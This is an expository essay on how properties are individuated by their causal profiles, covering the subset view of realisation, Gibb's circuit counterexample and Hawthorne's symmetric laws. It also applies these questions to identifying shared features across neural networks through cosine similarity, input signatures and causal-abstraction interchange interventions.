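Some philosophers respond to this contradiction by identifying only individual instances of a property with their physical bases. They say that this rubber band's elasticity is its polymer chains and that rod's elasticity is its lattice, but that elasticity in general is neither. *The Identity Theory* objects that even a single instance may not have a unique basis. A pill that contains two poisons might have two bases for its poisonousness at once. The subset view avoids this problem because each poison could contribute the powers that make the pill poisonous.

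### Why the backward-looking features run the other way

A property's causal profile also includes what can bring it about. Suppose that a burn (a) or a cut (b) can make a human's C-fibres fire, and that intense cold (c) or a magnetic field (d) can inflate a Martian's cavities. Anything that gives a creature R1 or R2 also gives it M. The full profiles are then:

| Property | What it contributes | What can bring it about |
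|---|---|---|
| R1 | {1, 2, 3} | {a, b} |
| R2 | {1, 2, 4} | {c, d} |
| M | {1, 2} | {a, b, c, d} |

M has fewer forward-looking features than either realiser, but more backward-looking ones, because there are more ways to be in pain than to have firing C-fibres. So M's profile as a whole is not part of R1's. Comparing full profiles still makes M one property, distinct from R1 and R2.

Shoemaker once included a backward-looking condition in his definition of realisation. The condition required that anything able to cause the realiser could also cause the realised property. Gibb reports that Shoemaker later dropped it because Brian McLaughlin had shown that it allowed a thing to have the realiser without the realised property. Even without this condition in the definition of realisation, a property's causes may still help determine which property it is.

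### One power with two owners

The subset view answers the exclusion argument by saying that pain and C-fibre firing share power 1, the power to make someone pull away. Because they share it, both cause the movement. Bennett compares this to two people who pay a bridge toll with a five-dollar note from a piggy bank that they own together. Both people pay, but the toll is paid only once. Strong emergence would require pain to give a fundamentally new power, such as 5 in the set {1, 2, 5}. Pain could then cause things that C-fibre firing could not.

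The answer works only if M and R1 have literally the same power on each occasion. As Bennett points out, it is not enough for M to have fewer powers. A rock has fewer powers than a phone of the same size, but if both are thrown at a window, each can still be enough to break it. It is also not enough for the powers to be exactly alike, because the same can happen with two identical rocks. The subset theorist therefore has to treat individual powers as things one can count and tell apart.

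Wilson says that talk of powers is only shorthand for what a feature contributes to a thing's effects. For example, a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls to the ground because it has mass. Even a follower of Hume can accept this. Bennett doubts that such a modest notion can support the subset view's answer to Kim. If powers are only shorthand, it is unclear what would make it true that pain and C-fibre firing contribute one power to the movement rather than two exactly similar ones. Bennett leaves open whether Wilson can explain this, but claims that the subset view commits its defenders to more than it appears to.

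In 2003 Bennett proposed another answer to Kim, which doesn't require countable powers. On her account, two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would have produced it without the other, as when either child's rock would have broken the window alone. But if C-fibre firing guarantees pain, it could not have produced the movement without pain. This answer does not explain why pain has any effects, but Bennett argues that the subset view does not explain this either, since it assumes that the subset is not empty. People can therefore resist the exclusion argument without accepting the subset view's account of what pain is, so the argument gives that view only limited support.

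### Gibb's circuit

The worked example relied on the claim that properties with the same conditional powers are identical. Gibb (2014), in *The causal criterion of property identity and the subtraction of powers*, argues that this is false, because combining two properties can remove powers as well as add them. If so, there could be properties A and B with different powers such that having both gives exactly the same powers as having A.

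A circuit that Gibb describes elsewhere can serve as an illustration if we leave out some of its bulbs. It has three switches. Switch A can be at 1 or 2, switch B at 3 or 4, and switch C at 5 or 6. The yellow bulb lights if A is at 1 and C is at 5. Both the yellow and the red bulb light if A is at 2, B is at 4 and C is at 5. The conditional powers are then:

- **A at 1:** {yellow if C is at 5}
- **B at 4:** {yellow if A is at 2 and C is at 5; red if A is at 2 and C is at 5}
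- **A at 1 and B at 4:** {yellow if C is at 5}

The combination does not give B's powers, because those require A to be at 2, and A cannot be at 1 and 2 at once. The combination therefore gives the same powers as having A at 1. But the two are different properties, since A can be at 1 while B is at 3.

Gibb's original circuit also has a green bulb, which lights if A is at 1, B is at 3 and C is at 5, so having A at 1 gives one more power, "green if B is at 3 and C is at 5". The combination of having A at 1 and B at 4 does not give this power, because B cannot be at 3 and 4 at once. The combination's powers are therefore a proper subset of the powers of having A at 1. By Shoemaker's definition, having A at 1 realises the combination. But a realiser is supposed to guarantee what it realises, and having A at 1 does not guarantee that B is at 4.

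These lists leave out some powers. Someone could wire a battery between the red and yellow bulbs so that the red bulb lights whenever B is at 4. Gibb replies by adding a strip of wood that makes this wiring impossible, and comparing the properties of the circuit with the strip in place. Each further power would need another obstacle. Gibb thinks we can always find one, and challenges defenders of the subset view to name a power that no obstacle could block. This reliance on obstacles makes the objection less secure than the simple lists make it seem, but it is still serious.

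One could add to the definition that a realiser must guarantee what it realises. Gibb objects that the account would then rely entirely on this requirement, and that the subset relation would not explain why the guarantee holds. One could also deny that there is a property of having A at 1 and B at 4, but many philosophers who believe only in sparse properties, including Armstrong, still accept combinations of them. A causal structuralist who is interested only in charge and mass might exclude switch positions. This is harder for a subset theorist, because pain is not a property of fundamental physics either, and any rule that excluded switch positions would have to allow pain.

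### Shoemaker's change of mind in 2011

Shoemaker originally kept his account of realisation separate from his causal theory of properties. If C-fibre firing could have had different powers under different laws, it would not guarantee pain in every possible world. As Gibb explains, Shoemaker solved this problem by including the laws in the realiser. C-fibre firing together with our laws would still guarantee pain, so a quidditist could accept the subset view.

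Shoemaker once thought that his account of realisation required only that properties with the same causal profile in a given world are identical, and not that a property has the same profile in every world. In *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity* (2011), he argued instead that, if physicalism is true, the account implies that the properties of macroscopic objects have their causal profiles essentially. So a physicalist who accepts the account cannot also say that the hardness of a table could have had quite different effects. Because this conclusion is about macroscopic objects, it does not directly settle whether the charge of a single electron could have had a different role. Shoemaker also offered a separate argument for the causal theory that does not assume physicalism.

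Gibb's circuit is a counterexample to the claim that two properties cannot have the same profile. The revision does not answer this counterexample because it supports a separate claim, that a property could not have had a different profile.

### What a shared profile requires

If Lewis is right that the property of being in pain causes nothing, a role functionalist cannot individuate it by its own effects. The property of being thirsty would cause nothing either, so the two would have the same empty set of powers, although they are different properties. A role functionalist can avoid this by showing that role properties do have effects, or by individuating them by their modal profiles, since a creature can be thirsty without being in pain.

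For Lewis, no single property fills the pain role in both humans and Martians, so there is no shared pain property for a causal and modal profile to individuate. The role determines which state counts as pain in each population, but it doesn't make C-fibre firing the state it is.

Subset theorists think that the profile individuates pain, but they may have to accept a view close to the brain-state theory that Putnam refused to take seriously. Clarke (2019), in *The Correlation Argument for Reductionism*, argues that if properties are individuated by their causal powers, then properties that necessarily go together are identical. The argument assumes that a cause is whatever makes a difference to its effect. Suppose, as Clarke does for illustration, that necessarily, a substance is alkaline if and only if it contains hydroxide ions or ammonium ions. If an alkaline liquid turns litmus paper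 blue, its being alkaline made a difference. But had it not been alkaline, it would have contained neither ion, so its containing one or the other made the same difference. The two properties have the same causes and effects, and therefore count as one.

The same argument applies to pain if R1 and R2 are its only possible realisers. If having R1 or R2 is a property at all, it can give only the powers that both states give, which are {1, 2}. By the causal criterion, that property is M. Subset theorists can accept this and still distinguish pain from each of its realisers, but they can't distinguish it from every property definable in physical terms unless they deny that "R1 or R2" defines a physical property. Clarke's argument also implies that being triangular and being trilateral are one property. Someone who thinks the corner-counting machine rings because a figure is triangular, not because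 it is trilateral, will therefore reject the assumption about causation.

Subset theorists also need human and Martian pain to give the same powers, which is harder to establish than the table suggests. Gibb reports Shoemaker's rule that two conditional powers are identical only if they are the same power and depend on the same further properties. C-fibre firing makes a human pull away if the human has muscles that respond to C-fibres. Cavity inflation makes a Martian pull away if the Martian has limbs that respond to fluid pressure. By Shoemaker's rule these are different conditional powers, so power 1 does not belong in both sets.

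One could replace both conditions with "if the creature has limbs that respond to whatever state fills its pain role". This restores the shared power, but the list of powers meant to define pain now mentions the pain role. Hawthorne's method of defining all the properties in a lawbook together might remove this circularity. Pain would then have the same profile in humans and Martians only if it had the same place in a whole system of states, including the states that move their limbs.

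## What counts as the same feature in a neural network

Whether separately trained neural networks share features is a question similar to whether humans and Martians share pain. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made three claims in *Zoom In*. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activation space. The second is that weights connect features to form circuits, small parts of the network that carry out recognisable computations. The third, which they called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across networks and tasks.

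The main example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved lines in one orientation. The researchers found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which differ in design. But the paper describes its evidence for universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks, as "anecdotal". It compares its claims with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

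Olah and colleagues also pointed out that two neurons can respond to nearly the same photographs without being the same feature. A detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dogs' bodies would be highly correlated, because most dogs have fur. Other researchers have since measured how much networks overlap, but their results depend on what they count as the same feature.

### Content and vehicle

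The word "feature" has two meanings in this research. Olah and colleagues use it for parts of a network when they write that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", and for parts of a dog when they describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads". *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of this kind and recommends a distinction that philosophers of mind apply to brains, between a representation's content, which is what it represents, and its vehicle, which is whatever does the representing. On a map, for example, the lines are a vehicle and the territory is the content.

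In a language model, the content might be that the subject of the sentence is plural, and the vehicle might be a direction in activation space. Two systems can share a content but not a vehicle, as English and French do with "dog" and "chien", or a vehicle but not a content, as they do with "chat", which means a conversation in English and a cat in French. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers can ask more precise questions if they separate what a model represents from which part of the model represents it.

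*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" for a pattern in the input, "feature vector" for the direction that encodes the pattern, and "feature activation" for a number measuring how strongly the pattern is present. If φ_i is the vector for feature i and f_i(x) is its activation on input x, a layer's activation vector is the sum of f_i(x)φ_i over all the features. In this usage, plurality is the feature, and a network has a vector for it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead use "feature" for any subspace of a representation, such as a line or plane through the origin, whether or not it means anything to people. Two researchers using these different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about two networks and still disagree about whether the networks share a feature.

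### The same direction

One test is whether two features have the same direction. Researchers usually measure this by the cosine of the angle between the features' vectors, u and v, which is u·v divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Comparing feature vectors by cosine similarity works best within one network. Suppose a researcher trains a language model a little further and wants to know whether it still stores plurality in the same way. The old and new vectors belong to the same space, and the later layers started out using that space in the same way, so a cosine close to 1 is good evidence that little has changed.

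Matching features by their position in the activation vector works much less well for two networks that started training from different random weights. The 37th entry of one network's vector may be unrelated to the 37th entry of the other's. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain that single entries of a language model's residual stream, its running list of numbers, should in theory have no special significance, but they found that some do. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each entry. Even if both networks have special entries, these may not be the same entries or do the same job.

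### The same inputs

A second test compares the inputs that activate each feature. It does not need a shared space, so it suits networks of different sizes and designs, as long as they can take the same texts or pictures. It also fits the definition in Olah and colleagues' glossary, where a feature is "a scalar function of the input", meaning a rule that assigns a number to every input. Two features that assign the same number to every input are the same function, even if their directions differ.

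*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a strict criterion for neurons. It records each neuron's activity on a sample of inputs as a "signature" and counts two neurons as identical on that sample if their signatures match for every input. It excludes neurons that are never active or always active, because matches between their signatures would be uninformative.

The result depends on the inputs sampled. A detector of plural nouns and a detector of nouns that end in "s" would have the same signature on a sample that contained only words like "key" and "keys", but would differ if the sample included "children" or "bus". This is the same problem as with hearts and kidneys, with possible texts in place of possible creatures. A larger sample helps, but even perfect agreement on every possible text would not show that the network uses the two features in the same way, because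 it might use one to choose verbs and leave the other unused.

Many researchers use a looser version and match features by short verbal descriptions of what activates them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) shows why this is risky. It reports three latents from different layers of a language model, all described as "references to coffee". They responded differently to a text about coffee and changed the model's output in different ways when used to steer it. The strict test would have distinguished them by their responses, so the case counts more against matching by description than against matching by inputs.

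### The same place in a causal graph

A third test concerns what produces a feature and what the feature affects. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that curve detectors really detect curves. Four concern the images that activate these neurons, and three concern the neurons' connections. A curve detector's incoming weights build it from simpler detectors of lines and curves, with positive weights arranged along the curve. Its outgoing weights feed detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Olah and colleagues also set a curve detector's weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

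The weights leading into a feature correspond to the backward-looking part of its causal profile, and the weights leading out correspond to the forward-looking part. A test for whether two features are the same needs both. Suppose one direction in a language model responds to plural subjects and another responds to the subject "you". Both raise the probability of "are", so only their inputs distinguish them. If two directions both respond to plural subjects, but one promotes plural verbs and the other promotes the pronoun "they" in the next sentence, only their outputs distinguish them.

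Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include both the causes and the effects of activations in their account of what makes activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, which makes them effects of something in the input, and the network must use this information, so they also cause its behaviour. The third condition is that the activations can misrepresent. For example, if an experimenter copies the information that a subject is plural into the activations for a singular sentence, the model should predictably become more likely to treat the subject as plural.

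A feature's place in the graph is hard to state without mentioning other features. A curve detector feeds circle detectors, and something counts as a circle detector partly because curve detectors feed it. Hawthorne's lawbook avoided this kind of circularity by describing the whole pattern at once. A method called causal abstraction does something similar for networks by comparing a network with a complete algorithm.

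### Swapping one variable in an algorithm and a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a small puzzle. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one does. One algorithm has two intermediate variables. Y₁ records whether the first pair matches and Y₂ whether the second does, and the answer is True if Y₁ and Y₂ are equal.

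A network that always gives the right answer may work in some other way, perhaps by having memorised all the answers. To find out whether it uses this algorithm, one compares the two when a single variable takes a value from another input:

1. Choose a base input, such as triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so both the algorithm and the network answer False.
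2. Choose a source input, such as square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Here the first pair does not match, so Y₁ is False.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but set Y₁ to the value it had on the source input. Y₁ and Y₂ are now both False, so the answer becomes True.
4. Run the network on the source input and record the activations of the neurons that supposedly carry Y₁. Then run it on the base input while holding those neurons at the recorded values.
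5. Check whether the network's answer has also become True.

Geiger and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 interchange interventions. They set the weights of one network by hand so that the first four neurons of its first hidden layer carry Y₁ and the next four carry Y₂. The 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs give 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable. The network matched the algorithm on all of them, and also when both variables took values from separate sources.

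A trained network usually doesn't agree with the algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the proportion of swaps on which the two give the same answer. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and this score only measures how often the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm's. The evidence about the network's inner workings therefore comes from swaps between different inputs.

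Formally, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network always has the effect that the algorithm predicts for the matching intervention. This requires an alignment, which assigns groups of neurons to variables and patterns of activity to values. One can think of an alignment as simplifying the network by ignoring some neurons, treating groups of others as single variables, and treating many different activity patterns as the same value.

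Geiger and colleagues compare the last of these with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, if two activity patterns always have the same effect on the answer, an algorithm can treat them as one value. But whoever writes the algorithm decides which effects to include. An algorithm that only chooses between singular and plural verbs would not distinguish Pythia-70m's plural latents for people from those for inanimate objects.

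### What an alignment map adds

In the cases so far, each variable had its own neurons, but networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Swapping those neurons would swap the other variables too. An alignment map is an invertible function that re-describes the activations so that each variable has its own part of the new description. The experimenter applies the map, swaps one part, and applies the inverse to return to the network's own activations.

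Geiger and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. A small network outputs 1 only if both are 1. It stores them in two neurons after a rotation of 20 degrees:

y₁ = x₁ cos 20° + x₂ sin 20°

y₂ = −x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network then undoes the rotation, adds the two values and outputs 1 if the sum is 2. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. Giving the base the source's value of x₁ should produce (1, 1), so the network should output 1. The network stores the base as about (0.34, 0.94) and the source as about (0.94, −0.34). If we copy only the first neuron's value from the source, we get (0.94, 0.94). Undoing the rotation then gives a sum of about 1.77, so the network still outputs 0. If we instead undo the rotation first, swap x₁ and rotate back, we get about (1.28, 0.60), and the network correctly outputs 1.

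In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which rotation to use. Geiger and colleagues report that one can learn a suitable rotation for a network trained on the shape puzzle, even though one cannot tell by looking at its weights whether it uses the algorithm. Some researchers allow more flexible maps than rotations, but this increases the risk of finding matches in networks that do not use the algorithm.

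### Two networks with perpendicular plurality directions

The same method can compare two networks. Suppose networks A and B each choose between "is", "are", "was" and "were". Let p be 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and let q be 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. Network A stores these values as (p, q), and network B stores them as (−q, p). Each network's last layer correctly decodes that network's format.

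Making the subject plural moves the activation vector in the direction (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. The cosine between these directions is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so they are unrelated by the test of direction. A's plurality direction lies along the same line as B's tense direction, (−1, 0).

Now take "Today the key" as the base and "Yesterday the keys" as the source, and swap only plurality:

| | Network A | Network B |
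|---|---|---|
| Base (singular, present) | (−1, −1), "is" | (1, −1), "is" |
| Source (plural, past) | (1, 1), "were" | (−1, 1), "were" |
| Base with the source's plurality | (1, −1), "are" | (1, 1), "are" |

The swap replaces the first entry in A and the second in B. Both networks change from "is" to "are", as they should if they keep number and tense separate. Both also behave as expected for all 16 combinations of base and source. A stores plurality in its first entry, but replacing the first entry in B would change B's answer to "was".

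B's code is A's rotated by 90 degrees. The alignment map for B undoes this rotation by taking (b₁, b₂) to (b₂, −b₁), which turns (−q, p) back into (p, q), so the two networks then have the same code. A 45-degree rotation would make every entry depend on both number and tense without losing any information, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with a similar diagram. A neuron may therefore respond to two unrelated things only because of the choice of coordinates.

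The plurality directions in A and B have the same content, respond to the same inputs and have the same effects, so they are the same feature by two of the three tests, though they are still different vehicles. Lewis's example of two calculators that carried a number in different registers suggests that this difference should not matter much, since both networks store plurality where their last layer reads it. Someone explaining how the networks work might reasonably describe both in the same way, but editing plurality in B still requires knowing which entry to change.

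### Networks that may not divide into features

All three tests require separate features to compare. The strong feature hypothesis is the further claim that a network does everything through directions in activation space, each of which stands for one thing that people can understand. If so, a complete list of features would be a complete description of the network. Plenty of evidence, including the experiments on grammatical number, supports a weaker hypothesis, that networks store many things as directions. That evidence does not establish the strong hypothesis, which has several difficulties.

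The world may not come in natural units for features to match. Suppose a network stores pictures of coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. It could use six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape. A large enough sparse autoencoder might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". Researchers find that the number of latents and how finely they divide things up depend on the experimenter's choices. Williams and colleagues question whether one division must be the true one. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without taking any of these to be the only correct level. On this view, two networks might share the feature "red circle" under one division and only "red" under another.

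A feature might also have a function inside the network without representing anything in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have something similar. It would be very hard to find such a counter by looking for texts that activate it. The causal test suits this case better, because it can identify the counter by what increases it and what it stops.

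A network might also have knowledge that isn't stored in any particular place. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can represent something without having an explicit symbol for it. A chess program might choose one move over another because it has searched through thousands of continuations. It stores its final choice, but it may have no part that stores the reason. Dennett also thought that a program can't represent all its rules explicitly. If it could apply a rule only by consulting an internal statement of the rule, it would need a further rule for how to apply that statement, and so on. Two programs could therefore share a piece of knowledge about chess without sharing a feature that an experimenter could swap.

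Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue that a network that does well on new data must have learned some of the structure in the world, so claims about what it has learned can be right or wrong. But they accept that no method of looking for this structure is neutral. Using a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. Their argument also leaves open whether the structure consists of features. The objection means that two networks could agree on every listed feature and still differ in how they work, but it does not cast doubt on plurality directions that experimenters have found and tested.

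### How much a claim about a feature asserts

Even for something as simple as plurality, "the network has this feature" can mean several things. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim in their survey of superposition, which is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Applied to plurality, they are:

- **Representation:** some method of reading the activations predicts plurality better than a guess made without them.
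- **Accessibility:** a stated kind of method recovers plurality to a stated accuracy.
- **Identification:** researchers have recovered the direction itself, apart from its sign, its length and its place in a list.
- **Functional substitution:** the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations.
- **Causal deployment:** changing plurality changes the model's behaviour through the pathway that researchers claim.
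- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the account correctly predicts the results of interventions that nobody used in building it.

The order does not reflect logical implication. Researchers may be able to read plurality from the activations but not identify a unique direction for it, and a reconstruction may preserve the model's behaviour without working the way the model does.

The second level refers to a kind of method because the choice of method can matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues consider two features that are independently on (1) or off (0), and a layer that can store only one number, the first feature minus the second. A linear method can account for only half of the variance in each feature. A method that reads positive numbers as the first feature and negative numbers as the second is wrong only when both are on, because they cancel out. If each is on 1% of the time, this method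 accounts for about 99% of the variance. A researcher who tried only linear methods might conclude that one network lacked a feature that another had, when the two networks had stored the same feature differently.

Joshi and colleagues give a similar warning about refusal, a language model's declining to answer a harmful request. If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is readable there, but the layer may not produce it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows only that the change works under the conditions tested. The model may have other mechanisms of refusal, and the same change may fail against new prompts designed to get around it.

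A claim that two networks share a feature needs the same kind of evidence from both. Solinsky and Pakhomov have such evidence for a modest causal claim, because changing a plural latent shifted the verb preferences of all three models. If they had changed the latent only in Gemma and only read plurality from Llama's activations, they would have shown that both models carry the information, but not that both use it.

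## Whether causal roles alone can tell properties apart

Curve detectors and circle detectors in an image classifier partly define each other, but this circularity is fairly harmless because researchers can start from the input images and output labels. Causal structuralists have no such starting point, since they define natural properties only by their causal relations to one another. If charge is defined by its relation to force, and force by its relation to charge, it may seem that nothing determines what either one is. Quidditists avoid the problem because they think charge and force have different natures regardless of what they do.

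### The circle and the regress

In 1927, Bertrand Russell thought that philosophers could reduce some supposedly real things to mere laws about other things, but that they had to stop somewhere. Otherwise everything in the world would be "each other's washing", a reference to people who try to make a living by taking in each other's laundry.

The philosopher E. J. Lowe developed the worry into an argument against Alexander Bird, who thinks that all the basic properties of physics are pure powers. A power's manifestation is what it brings about when something triggers it, and Bird thinks this is itself a power. Suppose there are only two powers, P and Q, and each is the power to produce the other. P's relation to Q can settle which power P is only if something has already settled which power Q is, but only Q's relation to P could settle that. Adding more powers makes the circle longer or the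 explanation endless, and still doesn't settle which power each one is.

*Inverse functionalism and the individuation of powers* (Yates 2017) explains that Lowe argued mainly by comparing powers with numbers and sets. Each natural number except 0, which starts the series, comes after a particular number. Each set is defined by its members, and only the empty set has none. Powers seem to have no such starting point, because a power without a manifestation would do nothing. Lowe concluded that some powers must have manifestations that are not powers.

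In *Individuating Powers*, Azzano (2023) thinks that Lowe wrongly treats individuation as a relation between things, when only facts can explain anything. Suppose p1 is the power to produce p2, p2 is the power to produce p3, and p3 is the power to produce p1. A certain power is p1 because it is a power to produce p2. This fact about what the power does is different from the fact that p2 is the power it is, so the explanation stops after one step and never returns to its starting point.

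This may be right about explanation, but it doesn't help anyone tell the powers in the ring apart. An investigator has to find p2 to find p1, p3 to find p2, and p1 to find p3. Azzano therefore also considers a stricter rule, under which anyone who names another power in an explanation must also explain which power that is. Under this rule, explaining the powers in the ring is circular.

### Telling dots apart by their arrows

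Structuralists can satisfy the stricter rule by not naming any powers. Hawthorne points out that functionalists about the mind define belief and desire together, and a Ramsified lawbook defines properties in the same way. Randall Dipert argued in 1997 that relations alone can make things distinct, and used graph theory to show how. Bird applied the idea to properties in 2007.

A graph here is a set of dots joined by arrows. Each dot stands for a power, and each arrow runs from a power to its manifestation. Suppose someone labels the dots and then rearranges the labels. The rearrangement leaves the graph unchanged if the arrows connect the same labels in the same direction as before. Leaving every label in place trivially does this. A graph is asymmetric if no other rearrangement leaves it unchanged.

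The ring of three is not asymmetric, because one can move every label one place along and get the same arrows. Azzano also gives an example with four powers that is asymmetric:

p1 → p2, p2 → p3, p3 → p4, p4 → p2

No arrow leads to p1, and two arrows lead to p2. The power that p2 produces is p3, and the power that p3 produces is p4. Each dot therefore has its own description, even though three of them still form a ring. With "M" for "is a power to produce", Azzano writes the condition for being p1 as:

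∃x1 ∃x2 ∃x3 (x M x1 ∧ x1 M x2 ∧ x2 M x3 ∧ x3 M x1)

All four powers meet this condition if it is read literally. For example, p4 produces p2, the arrows lead from p2 round the ring and back to p2, and the formula allows x and x3 to be the same power. We can fix this with a closure clause like those in Hawthorne's lawbook. If we add that nothing produces x, only p1 meets the condition.

Lowe accepted that a unique place in a graph is enough to tell a power apart from the others, but denied that it makes the power what it is. Fingerprints, similarly, distinguish people without making them who they are. *The Regress of Pure Powers Revisited* also rejects Bird's answer. Bird had objected that the regress arguments presuppose their conclusion, that powers depend on something else for their nature. According to the paper, this dependence is a popular assumption about pure powers, not the conclusion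 of the arguments. Structuralists can at least reply that the fingerprint comparison assumes what they deny, that a power is something more than its place in the graph, as a person is more than their fingerprints.

A more serious problem arises if a world contains two separate copies of the four-power graph. Each description would then fit two powers, and swapping the copies would change nothing. Azzano regards such copies as an idle possibility because no scientific evidence could support their existence. But anyone who thinks that a role is sufficient for being a certain property must hold that such copies are impossible.

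### Two properties with one role

Hawthorne describes a symmetry that is harder to dismiss, because the properties involved work together. In this world there are four properties and three laws:

A N C

B N C

(A and B) N D

For example, suppose either of two powders turns a glass of water blue, and both together turn it blue and make it fizz. A is the property of containing one powder, B is the property of containing the other, and the powders differ in no other way.

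Exchanging A and B throughout turns "A N C" into "B N C", "B N C" into "A N C", and "(A and B) N D" into "(B and A) N D". These are the same three laws in a different order. B therefore also meets the condition that the Ramsified lawbook provides for being A. Since structuralists hold that anything that meets this condition is A, they have to conclude that A and B are one property.

But the laws seem to require two properties. If A and B were one property, having both would be the same as having A, so A alone would produce D. Water with only one of the powders in it would then fizz, and it doesn't.

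Gibbs (2018), in *Causal Essentialism and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, reads the laws differently. As written, all three would be true if A and B were a single property that produced both C and D. That is correct, but the lawbook is meant to be complete. If it includes the closure clause that A by itself necessitates C and nothing else, then A and B cannot be the same.

The two square roots of −1, i and −i, are a similar pair in mathematics. If we exchange them everywhere, every true equation of ordinary arithmetic stays true, but they are still two different numbers.

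Hawthorne admits that an example from science would be better. People who cannot tell A from B might explain their observations by different laws, on which one property produces only C and the other produces both C and D. But if the powders were in two jars, an experimenter would find that each by itself only turned water blue, and the fizzing would show that the jars held different powders. The experimenter could then talk about "the powder in the left-hand jar", but would be identifying it by its location and not by what it does.

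Structuralists can't easily reject the case as far-fetched, because this lawbook is consistent and Hawthorne's replacement for Lewis's principle of recombination allows every consistent lawbook.

### Ruling out symmetrical laws

Bird requires the structure of properties to be asymmetric, so on his view Hawthorne's case is impossible. Gibbs objects to this requirement with an argument modelled on Robert Adams's argument about the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that no two things are exactly alike.

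The identity of indiscernibles is trivially true if any property can count as a difference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* notes. Each object is the only one with the property of being that very object. The controversial version of the principle excludes such properties. In 1952 Max Black challenged it by imagining a universe that contains only two iron spheres, exactly alike. In 1979 Adams reached this universe by starting from one in which the spheres are almost alike. Gibbs extends the argument to a series of worlds in which one sphere has a dent that is slightly smaller in each world than in the last. Removing the last trace of the dent should surely leave two spheres, not one.

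For properties, Gibbs starts with a world where F necessitates nine properties and H necessitates one other. Further laws distinguish the nine from each other. In each later world, F necessitates one property fewer and H one more:

| World | Properties that F necessitates | Properties that H necessitates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The roles of F and H differ in the first four worlds, each of which contains twelve properties. In the fifth world their roles mirror each other, so a strict structuralist has to say that F is H and that the properties they necessitate are also the same, which leaves only six properties. A small change in the laws has halved the number of properties, although the same change between the earlier worlds left it at twelve. Gibbs compares this to a theory on which space could have three, four or six dimensions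 but not five.

But gradual changes do sometimes end in a sudden drop. An ellipse has two foci, which move closer together as it becomes rounder, and a circle has only one. No one thinks geometry is incomplete for lacking a circle with two foci. A structuralist could say that F and H similarly become one property when nothing distinguishes their roles, because a property is nothing more than its role. The comparison isn't perfect, since a circle with two foci is a contradiction, whereas a lawbook can consistently state that F and H are distinct. Gibbs makes a related point, that structuralists can describe the world they exclude. They have to add a rule to forbid it, which counts against their view but does not refute it.

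### Duplicates within one world

Hawthorne suggests that structuralists accept symmetrical laws and weaken their view, using Lewis's counterpart theory. Lewis thought that he might have been one of a pair of twins, either the first-born or the second-born. A single world with a pair of twins is enough for both possibilities, because each twin resembles Lewis in the relevant ways and so represents a way he could have been.

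The same idea works for properties. Suppose two glasses contain only A's powder and a third contains only B's. It seems that B could instead have been in two glasses and A in one. Quidditists think this would be a different world, but Hawthorne's structuralist thinks there is just one world, where one property occurs in two glasses and its duplicate in one. That world contains two possibilities for A, which could be the more common property or the rarer one.

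On this version, two properties in the same world can have the same causal profile, but two worlds with the same structure cannot differ only in which properties have which roles. Charge and mass therefore still can't swap roles. But structuralists who accept this version must give up the claim that having a certain causal profile is sufficient for being a certain property, since two distinct properties can share a profile. To explain what makes those properties distinct, they can say only that the laws require two.

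Some ignorance also returns because, as Gibbs points out about laws of this kind, someone who sees C produced twice cannot tell whether the same property produced it both times. Hawthorne nevertheless considers this the best form of structuralism. He thinks that anyone who accepts symmetrical roles but rejects counterpart theory has to give up structuralism.

### Keeping the other properties' names

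Modest structuralism, the milder view that tempted Shoemaker, replaces only the name of the property in question. The condition for being B is then:

v N C, and (A and v) N D

B meets this condition, but A does not, because having A twice is just having A, and A alone does not produce D. Modest structuralism can therefore distinguish A from B. But each property's condition mentions the other property, so anyone worried by Russell's joke about washing still has reason to be.

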